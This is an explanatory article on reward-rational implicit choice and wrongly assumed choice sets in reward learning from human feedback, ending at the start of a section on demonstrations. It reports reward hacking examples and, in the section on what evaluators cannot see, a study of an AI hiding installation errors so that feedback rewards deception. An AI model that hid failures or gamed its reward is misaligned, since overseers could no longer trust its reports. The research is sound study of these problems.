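# Reward-rational implicit choice and wrongly assumed choice sets in learning from human feedback

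## How human feedback is read as a choice among options

Reward-rational implicit choice is a mathematical model of the feedback people give machines. It treats every piece of feedback, from a demonstration to a press of the off switch, as a choice from a set of options, and it assumes that people tend to choose what is better by their own standards. Given the options, a system can then infer those standards from the choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed the model as a common description of methods that researchers had developed separately for each kind of feedback.

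People seldom say what their options were, so the system has to assume them and can be wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, named this error choice set misspecification and found that in the worst case it leads a system to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

### Why systems learn rewards from people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. A reward function assigns this score to each trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's complete path across a room. Engineers can write the reward function by hand, but one that looks sensible often goes wrong once a system starts to maximise it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe self-driving cars that earn reward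 for the average speed of traffic. The cars may learn to block the on-ramps to stop other vehicles from joining the highway and slowing it down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, mention a vacuum cleaner that spits out dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of trying to win. The usual remedy is to watch the misbehaviour, edit the reward function and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and her co-authors suspect that this is slow and requires expertise that many specialists in medicine or transport lack.

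Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attribute the problem to human preferences, which they consider too complex to write out in full. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to produce catastrophic ones, whether the goal is written in code or learned from human choices. Learning from people therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Its appeal is that people keep producing evidence about what they want, and a system that treats this as evidence can stay unsure while there is little of it.

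People give some of the evidence deliberately, such as by demonstrating a task or answering a question, and some of it unintentionally. A person who shoves a robot arm aside wants it out of the way now, but the shove is also evidence of where the arm should go in future. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence too, because someone had to line them up. Reward inference turns such behaviour into a probability distribution over reward functions, and the system that does this is called the learner.

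### The options and what they stand for

The formalism of Jeon and colleagues needs a choice set, the options from which the person chose. In a comparison, this set is explicit because the person sees two trajectories and picks one. In a demonstration, it is implicit. The learner supposes that the person picked the demonstrated path over every other path they might have taken, even though nobody listed those paths. Implicit sets have an advantage, because a person can mentally search through far more options than a screen could show. But the learner cannot observe an implicit set, so it has to assume what the set contains and may be wrong.

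The learner also needs a way to score the options. A reward function scores trajectories, but a button press or a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" is not a trajectory. The grounding function therefore maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. In a comparison, each option is already a trajectory, so it maps to itself. With an off switch, pressing the switch maps to the trajectory in which the robot does what it had done up to that moment and then stays still until time runs out. Leaving the switch alone maps to the trajectory the robot was going to complete. Once the learner has both the set of options and the grounding function, it can treat a press of the switch as an ordinary comparison between two trajectories and conclude that the person probably preferred the one in which the robot stops.

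### From a choice to a belief about the reward

People make mistakes, so the model gives better options a higher probability without making them certain. It uses the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c^*$ from the choice set $C$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for a trajectory and $r(\xi)$ for its reward. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to a distribution over trajectories, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average reward over that distribution. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks better options. The denominator sums over every option $c$ in the choice set so that the probabilities add up to one.

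A person choosing between two options with rewards 1 and 0 picks each with a probability of 50% when $\beta = 0$. The probability of picking the better option rises to $e/(e+1)$, about 73%, when $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99% when $\beta = 5$. Only the difference in reward matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

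The learner runs the rule in reverse by Bayes' theorem. When each option stands for a single trajectory, the update is:

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\right)} \cdot P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the learner's belief in the reward function $r$ before the feedback, and $P(r \mid c^*)$ is its belief afterwards. The fraction in the middle is the Boltzmann probability of the choice. The constant $Z$ makes the beliefs over all candidate reward functions sum to one.

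Most of the errors in later cases arise in the denominator of that middle fraction. Suppose a candidate reward function assigns very high reward to some of the options the person passed over. The sum in the denominator is then large, the actual choice looks improbable, and the learner lowers its credence in the candidate. The options the person did not take are therefore evidence too. If the learner includes options in the sum that the person never had, it counts them as evidence even though the person never rejected them.

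The sum is also hard to compute in practice. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the choice set for a demonstration can be infinite, so engineers resort to finite state spaces, linear reward functions, substitute objectives or sampling. Many methods also forgo the full distribution over reward functions and look only for the one that makes the observed feedback most probable.

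When $\beta$ is very large, the person practically never picks anything but the best option, and the probabilities harden into inequalities:

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

The trajectory behind the chosen option must be at least as good as the trajectory behind every other option. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance travelled and the time spent on a rug, each such inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat plane and rules out one side. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the size of the remaining region to measure how much different kinds of feedback reveal. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, because a demonstration yields many inequalities and a comparison yields one. With unlimited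 feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, because they can also rank two mediocre paths, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best path above the rest. Off-switch feedback left the largest region in both settings.

Inequalities never single out one reward function, because a function that gives every trajectory the same number satisfies all of them. They also rule out reward functions permanently, so a learner that discards the true one because of misleading feedback cannot get it back. A learner that works with probabilities can recover if better evidence follows.

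### Where the Boltzmann rule comes from

The rule is older than reward learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive value and that people choose it in proportion to its share of the total. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, write this as

$$P(a, M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b)}$$

where $M$ is the menu on offer, $a$ is the chosen option, $b$ runs over all the options on the menu and $v$ gives each option its value. Set $u(a) = \ln v(a)$, so that $v(a) = e^{u(a)}$, and the formula becomes the one that economists know as the logit model and computer scientists as the softmax function. Substituting $\beta$ times the reward for $u$ gives the Boltzmann rule.

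Luce derived his rule from an axiom about menus. The probability of choosing $a$ from a large menu must equal the probability that the choice from the large menu falls within a smaller menu containing $a$, multiplied by the probability of choosing $a$ when only the smaller menu is on offer. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available. If somebody picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice leaves the ratio at two to one. An error about the menu can still affect what a learner infers, because the learner compares the probability of a single option under two reward functions. The denominators differ between the reward functions, so they do not cancel as they do when comparing two options under one reward function.

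The rest of the formalism came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early formulation in 2000. According to Jeon and colleagues, the first methods used inequalities and penalised violations of them. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a full Bayesian version in 2007, and Brian Ziebart and his co-authors followed in 2008 with one that searched for the most probable reward function. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the demonstrator in these later models as someone who acts almost at random when the available actions lead to similar total rewards and nearly always chooses the best action when the totals differ greatly. The 2020 formalism extended this treatment from demonstrations to other kinds of feedback.

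Jeon and her co-authors also offered a reason to expect the exponential form. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people do not search for the best option but settle for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Suppose that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount $\varepsilon$ on average:

$$\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\, r(\psi(c)) = \max_{c \in C} r(\psi(c)) - \varepsilon$$

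Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the person picks option $c$. Many different sets of probabilities satisfy the equation. The principle of maximum entropy says to take the most spread-out one, because any other would build in some further assumption about the person. Entropy, the measure of spread, is $-\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$. To maximise it under the constraint, one attaches a multiplier $\beta$ to the reward equation and another, $\lambda$, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, and sets the derivative for each option to zero:

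$$-\ln p(c) - 1 + \beta \, r(\psi(c)) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(c)$ gives a constant times $\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))$, which is the Boltzmann rule. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ is the multiplier that enforces the person's average shortfall. The smaller the shortfall, the larger $\beta$. With two options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.01 to $\beta = 4.6$. A shortfall of 0.5 corresponds to choosing at random, with $\beta = 0$. A larger shortfall makes $\beta$ negative and describes a person who prefers the worse option.

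The argument shows that the rule adds as little as possible to the assumption of an average error, but not that people err in this pattern. The $\beta$ that matches a given average error also depends on the choice set. If the same person, with the same shortfall of 0.27, chooses among ten options, one worth 1 and nine worth nothing, the matching $\beta$ becomes about 3.2. A coefficient measured on pairs of options therefore may not hold for a demonstration with thousands of alternatives, and a learner that is wrong about the set may be wrong about $\beta$ too.

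### One recipe for eight kinds of feedback

The table gives the choice set and the grounding that Jeon and colleagues assign to the main kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory that the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Correction (a push on a moving robot) | Every push that the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
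| Off switch | Press the switch, or do nothing | Pressing: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the planned trajectory in full |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, each equally likely |
| Reward and punishment | Reward, or punish | Reward: the trajectory that the robot took. Punishment: the trajectory that the person expected |
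| Hand-written proxy reward | Every reward function that the designer might have written | The robot's behaviour in the training environment under that reward function |
| State in which people left a room | Every state in which the room could have ended up | All past trajectories of the people that end in that state, each equally likely |

The table's entries are modelling decisions, and researchers make them differently. In the table, the person chooses a correction from all possible pushes. Larian and colleagues give a correction just two options, the corrected trajectory and the original one. A learner that assumes the larger set concludes that the push was better than a slightly harder push or one a little to the left, while a learner that assumes the smaller set concludes only that it was better than leaving the robot alone. The learner gets more information from each push with the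 larger set, provided that the person could control the push that finely.

Rewards and punishments need interpretation, because trainers may respond to the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. Some workers were told beforehand that their dog was bad at the task, others that it was alright or good, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They thus judged the step against what they had come to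 expect, which is why the table grounds a punishment in the expected trajectory. The result for the "alright" dogs fits less well. If those trainers had expected more of the same, the expected and actual trajectories would have been identical and the Boltzmann rule would predict reward and punishment equally often, yet the typical response was a punishment. Perhaps they expected the dog to improve, but a learner has no direct way to check, because it cannot observe the trajectory a trainer expects.

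A hand-written reward function can also serve as feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted, assuming that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour during the tests, so the choice of proxy gives no information about lava and the robot remains uncertain about it. A planner that guards against the worst plausible reward function therefore avoids the lava, but it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In simulated grid worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, though both did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues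 instead keep the proxy and learn a correction to it from comparisons between the behaviour it produces and that of a reference system. In their benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

The state of a room can be feedback even though nobody intends it as such. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people there have presumably been walking around it. Shah and colleagues compute how probable the observed state is under each candidate reward function by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it. The version in the table averages the rewards of those pasts, which gives similar but not identical answers. In small simulated rooms, the method learned to spare the vase, and to harvest apples because some were already in a basket. It failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken.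 No sensible past would have broken that vase, so finding it intact gave no evidence about whether the person wanted it spared, and the robot walked straight through it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum over all pasts with learned models that simulate backwards in time, and reproduced the skills of simulated robots from a single state. When tidying, the household robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) decides where new objects belong by looking at how its user has already arranged the others. It does less well with users who would accept several places for the same object.

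### A shopper who notices one packet

Freedman and colleagues introduce the problem of wrongly assumed choice sets with a supermarket example. A shop sells two packets of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and doesn't mind paying more for fewer peanuts.

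A made-up example shows the size of the error. Suppose the shopper either "likes flashy" or "likes value", and the learner starts by giving each taste a probability of 50%. The packet that matches the shopper's taste has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The learner assumes that the choice set contains both packets, so it expects a shopper who likes flashy packets to buy the flashy one with probability 73%, and a shopper who likes value to buy it with probability 27%. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the learner's belief in "likes flashy" rises from 50% to 73%.

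The actual choice set contains one packet. A person with only one option takes it whatever their taste, so the probability of the purchase is 100% in both cases. By Bayes' theorem, the belief stays at 50%.

More data makes this worse. If the purchases are independent given the shopper's taste, each one multiplies the learner's odds by $e$, about 2.7. After ten identical purchases, the odds in favour of "likes flashy" are $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000 to 1, when they should still be even. Estimating $\beta$ from the data would not help, because ten flashy packets in a row suggest a very consistent shopper, so the learner would raise $\beta$ and become even more certain. In the limit of large $\beta$, a single purchase rules out "likes value".

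The learner cannot detect this mistake from the purchases, because the flashy packet is in both the actual choice set and the assumed one. It could detect the mistake if the shopper bought a packet that it assumed the store did not stock. The learner can also make the opposite error. If it assumes that the store sells only the flashy packet when the shopper in fact compared the two, it learns nothing from an informative choice. Freedman and her co-authors sort such mismatches into five classes, some much more harmful than others.

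A problem similar to the peanut problem can arise even when people see both options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two answers from a language model, and lets $\beta$ vary between pairs with how much of the relevant difference they notice. If one answer contains a serious error that few readers spot, the votes split almost evenly, and a learner that assumes constant attention estimates that the two answers are about equally good. Uneven attention can also distort a ranking. In an example with three items, the majority favours the better item in every pair, but the standard fit ranks the second-best item first. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate what people value from what they noticed, so collecting more votes does not resolve the ambiguity. Other measurements may help. In a data set of simple perceptual comparisons, response times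 gave information about the size of the difference between two options that the individual choices did not.

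## Choosing between options shown on a screen

A comparison seems to spare the learner from guessing the choice set, because both options are on display. For options A and B, the Boltzmann rule reduces to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \, (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after the two authors who published it in 1952. A and B can be two short clips of a moving robot, in which case the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps. They can also be two answers from a language model to the same question.

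Suppose that 80 of 100 people prefer answer A to B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. With $\beta = 1$, the formula turns these shares into differences in reward: $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$ between A and B, and $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ between B and C. If C's reward is set to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.79. The learner can predict that 86% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared the two. The comparisons determine only differences in reward, so they don't show whether any of the three answers is good.

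### How developers use comparisons

Developers of language models do this calculation by training a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score, until the formula assigns a high probability to the recorded choices. Then they train the language model to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes this procedure and a common shortcut, direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The shortcut scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the language model being trained than under the original model, on a logarithmic scale.

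*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) calls binary comparison an established way to collect human feedback on a large scale. But not every pair in today's training data records a human choice. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on about 109,000 pairs from public collections. In one collection, professional annotators judged the answers and explained their ratings. The makers of another planted bugs in programs and paired each broken version with a corrected one. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), an in-house reward model scored sampled pieces of writing, and the developers built pairs from the scores. For safety training, they paired an answer from their model with a refusal they had induced the same model to write, after refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Nobody chose between the two texts in such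 a pair, but the training formula treats the pair as a human choice.

### Near-duplicates among the options

Even when every option is shown, the formula predicts choices badly if some options are nearly the same. This is because it follows Luce's axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each get 50% of the choices, so the learner gives them equal rewards. If the options then include "feline", with the same reward, the formula predicts a third of the choices for each word. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", so its share should stay at 50%, while cat lovers would split between "cat" and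 "feline".

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this with paths across a grid. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Everyone saw an obstacle in the middle of the grid and chose a path from start to goal. Forty people had one good path to the left of the obstacle and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other 37 had the same two paths plus two more on the right with the same length and number of turns, and 41% of them went left.

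The Boltzmann prediction for the second group can be calculated from the first group's choices. In the first group, the odds of choosing the left path over the single right-hand path were 0.475 to 0.525, or about 0.9 to 1. With three equally good right-hand paths, the predicted share choosing the left path is $0.9/(0.9 + 3)$, or about 23%.

Bobu and her co-authors proposed a model that divides the weight of each trajectory by how crowded its neighbourhood is. They called it LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections":

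$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(r(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \bar{\xi}) \, d\bar{\xi}}$$

The function $s(\xi, \bar{\xi})$ measures how similar two trajectories are in features such as length or distance from an obstacle, and it falls off along a bell curve as they differ more. The integral adds up this similarity over all trajectories $\bar{\xi}$. In the grid, each right-hand path is assigned three times the density of the left one, so the three paths together weigh as much as one, and the prediction for the left path stays at 47.5%.

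The observed 41% (15 of 37 people) differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, a true share anywhere from about 25% to 56% would fit that result, so the experiment is better evidence against the Boltzmann rule than for LESS in particular. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

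Crowding also affects how much a learner infers from a choice. If many trajectories resemble the one a person demonstrated, they too score well under the reward function that explains it, which enlarges the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and makes the learner infer too little. The learner infers too much from a demonstration with few neighbours. Bobu and her co-authors simulated demonstrations in a grid with two objects, which the demonstrator might want to approach or avoid. The LESS and Boltzmann learners each did better on demonstrations generated by their own choice rule. The case for LESS in reward inference therefore depends on whether people choose that way, and the evidence that they do is the small path experiment.

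With a real robot arm, the learner has to work from a sample of trajectories, which in effect becomes its assumed choice set. Twelve people guided an arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. For each demonstration, the researchers drew ten different samples of alternatives and measured how much the learner's conclusions varied between them. In the laptop task, LESS gave steadier conclusions than the Boltzmann learner with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was steadier. They suspect that among twelve demonstrations there is usually one in a sparse region, and that the Boltzmann learner gives it so much weight that the sample hardly matters. The researchers could not check whether the steadier conclusions were correct, because they did not know the participants'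 true reward functions.

In language-model training, duplicates become a problem as soon as people choose among more than two answers. Xu and colleagues imagine a list with two messages of one kind, which 60% of people prefer, and one message of another kind, which 40% prefer. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model that fits these shares scores the less popular kind higher, by $\ln(4/3) = 0.29$. Xu and colleagues then produced the effect with real models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs, with one answer from each system, identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When the training lists instead contained three answers from GPT-4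 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

Showing people only pairs prevents this splitting of votes, but near-duplicates in the data set can still distort the reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this for the standard way of fitting one. If everybody shared one reward function and followed the Boltzmann rule, extra copies of an answer would make no difference, given enough data. When people disagree, the fit ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the answers in the data set, so adding near-duplicates can change the ranking.

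In a made-up example, three descriptions of Paris focus on romance, art and food. 60% of people prefer romance to art, 65% prefer art to food, and romance and food tie. Romance ranks first because it wins 55% of its comparisons on average, while art wins 52.5%. If a near-copy of the food description is added, art is compared with food twice, so its average rises to 56.7%, while that of romance falls to 53.3%. Art now ranks first, although nobody's taste has changed.

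In a case study by Procaccia and colleagues, which used a language model as the annotators, near-copies moved the top score from romance to art in this way. They correct for this by weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so that copies share one weight. With these weights, adding near-copies barely changed the scores. They do not know how common such duplicates are in real training data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related reversal in synthetic data. The trained model almost always chose option B when the data covered two options, and almost always chose option R after a third was added.

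### What people expect to happen next

People may also judge more than the options on the screen, because a short clip of a robot may make them think about what happens after it ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge of the grid. Clip B takes two steps and ends elsewhere. A is better if only the steps count. But two people who both want the robot to reach the treasure may choose differently because they hold different beliefs about the grid. Someone who regards the left edge as a dead end will prefer B, while someone who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer A.

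The authors compare three ways in which a person might score a clip with states $s_0, \ldots, s_T$ and actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}$.

| Score | Formula | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ | Only the steps in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \left[Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t)\right]$ | How far each step falls short of the best possible one |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The steps, plus what they expect after the last state |

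Here $V_*(s)$ is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from state $s$ onwards, and $Q_*(s, a)$ is the total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best behaviour. The function $V$ in the last row represents the person's own expectations, which may be wrong.

The partial return is the usual choice in reward learning. Marklund and Van Roy argue for the bootstrapped return because it lets the learner separate what people want from what they believe. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. They prove that any pair that reproduces the person's preferences contains a reward function aligned with the person's goals, under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, and that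 the starting point's effect on that future eventually wears off. The separation is possible because $V$ depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, the $V$ terms cancel and the choice depends on $r$ alone.

Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid with 25 squares, but one of them believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. It learned faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state.

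A learner that ignores expectations can get a preference backwards. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the person values the state at the end of the first clip at 1 and the state at the end of the second at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so with $\beta = 1$ the person picks the first clip with probability 82%. If the data contain many such pairs, a learner that counts only the steps shown concludes that the first action is better. The opposite mistake is harmless, because if people judge only the steps shown, a learner that allows for expectations can set $V$ to zero everywhere. But none of the three models recovers the right goals if people judge by cumulative advantage and are wrong about how the world works.

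In the terms of the 2020 formalism, the learner in these cases has the right choice set (the clips the person saw) but the wrong grounding function, because it maps those clips to the wrong futures.

### What people cannot see

Evaluators often see only part of what they judge. ChatGPT users, for example, can give an answer a thumbs up without having seen the web pages it draws on. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a person as choosing between two observations, $o$ and $o'$, by what they believe lies behind each:

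$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\left(\beta \left(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[r(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[r(\xi)]\right)\right)$$

$B(\xi \mid o)$ is the probability that the person gives to trajectory $\xi$ after observing $o$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The paper itself presents this as a case of reward-rational implicit choice in which the person's belief is the grounding function.

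One of their examples is an AI system that installs software and can suppress error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible error is worth −5 to the evaluator, a skipped installation 0, and a failed installation with hidden errors −6. If the log shows no errors and the evaluator considers the last two equally likely, they value that log at −3 and so prefer it to one with an error message. They would prefer the error message only if they thought the probability of hidden errors was above 83%. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything concludes that hidden failures are better than visible ones, and training on this conclusion rewards the system for hiding errors.

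Lang and his co-authors prove that if each state always produces the same observation and training of this kind leads a system away from the best behaviour, the result is what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the system more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour. Overjustification means that the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by producing a long log to prove that an installation succeeded when the evaluator would rather not read it.

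Lang and colleagues tested whether a learner could correct for what the evaluator did not see. In four simulated cases where standard training had failed, they gave the learner an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, several reward functions fit the choices equally well, and more comparisons would not have helped. Nobody has an exact description of a real evaluator's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing them by the strength of a set of features instead of by complete trajectories, but this is so far theoretical.

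### Signals from everyday chatbot use

Most people who use a chatbot never compare two answers. They complain, rephrase, edit the text or move on, and the alternatives to each action are again unstated. Studies of these signals do not describe a choice set or use the reward-rational choice formalism, so applying it here is an interpretation.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 82% of the messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. If a learner assumed that people had to choose between praise and complaint, 17 complaints for every compliment would suggest that nearly all the answers were bad. But people can also ask their next question without commenting on the answer, and satisfied people probably do this most of the time.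 People shown thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have a similar third option, which is to click neither.

Peng and his co-authors dropped most of the neutral messages and trained reward models on the remaining 186,000 examples, graded on a four-level scale from rejection to satisfaction. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of one benchmark, where the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. It trailed seven of those eight on another benchmark.

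The result depended heavily on complaints about refusals. The researchers corrected the labels of just 572 examples in which a person had objected to a justified refusal. Without the corrections, their smaller model's accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%. Peng and colleagues call the uncorrected complaints noise, but they are accurate evidence that the person wanted an answer, even though the developers wanted a refusal.

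Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much more feedback in the same collection. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. The sample is small, and the count includes rephrased requests and requests for clarification. "Could you label the y-axis?" may be a complaint about the last answer or the next task, depending on what the person could have expected from the first attempt.

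Praise was also a poor guide. In LMSYS, a dataset from a site where people test chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, and people used praise to encourage it to continue. A learner that treats this praise as a judgement of the answer would learn to repeat the answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a model called Vicuna on WildChat to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, its score on a benchmark of short questions hardly changed, from 6.09 to 6.15, and its score on a harder benchmark fell from 26.0 to 24.3. They also had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers using the criticism. Training on the rewrites raised the first score to 6.86 but lowered the second to 23.4.

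Another approach uses the content of a complaint without listing what else the person could have said. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a person writes "I said YES or NO only" after the model has ignored that instruction. The method computes the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer, with and without the complaint in view. Words that are less probable with the complaint count as mistakes. This avoids an assumption about the choice set, but it relies on the model to interpret the complaint correctly.

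Edits are more informative, because the person supplies a better text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edit in three ways: as a demonstration to imitate, as a comparison in which the edited text is better than the original draft, and as a cost, where more changes mean a worse draft. Treating the edit as a demonstration assumes that the choice set was everything the person could have written, while treating it as a comparison assumes that it was only the draft and the edited text. The first assumption is too strong if people stop editing once a text is good enough, and according to the paper, imitating partial improvements can lead to poor results. In the paper's experiments, methods that combined these interpretations did better than any single one.

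Those experiments used simulated users, however, and real people have reasons to edit or not that have little to do with quality. Misra and colleagues assume that the odds of changing one text into another, rather than the reverse, depend only on how good the two texts are. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from this assumption. An unedited draft has an edit cost of zero. But someone may send a mediocre email because fixing it would take too long, and a learner that doesn't include effort in its model of the options will treat this as approval.

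A button that generates a new answer adds an option that is not on the screen. Under the formalism, pressing it stands for the whole range of answers that the person expects the model to produce. If the current answer is worth 1 to them and they expect another attempt to be worth 1.5 on average, they press the button with a probability of 62% when $\beta = 1$, ignoring the wait. A person who expects the next answer to be no better has little reason to press it, however bad the current one is. To interpret the use of the button, the learner therefore has to know what answers people expect from the model as well as what answers they want.

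People can also reject every option shown. Xu and his co-authors mention customer-service staff who receive several suggested replies and either pick one or write their own. Someone who writes a reply has chosen it over the suggestions, from all the replies they could think of. If developers keep only the cases in which somebody picked a suggestion, the learner gets no data from the cases in which every suggestion was inadequate.

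## Demonstrations in grid worlds when the learner assumes the wrong options

A person who demonstrates a task is like the employee who ignores the suggested replies and writes a new one. When someone steers a robot across a room, the learner cannot tell which other paths they considered and rejected, which never occurred to them, and which they lacked the skill to steer. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as rejected. In 2026, Larian and colleagues still made an equally broad assumption about each step, that the demonstrator chooses among all combinations of state and action.

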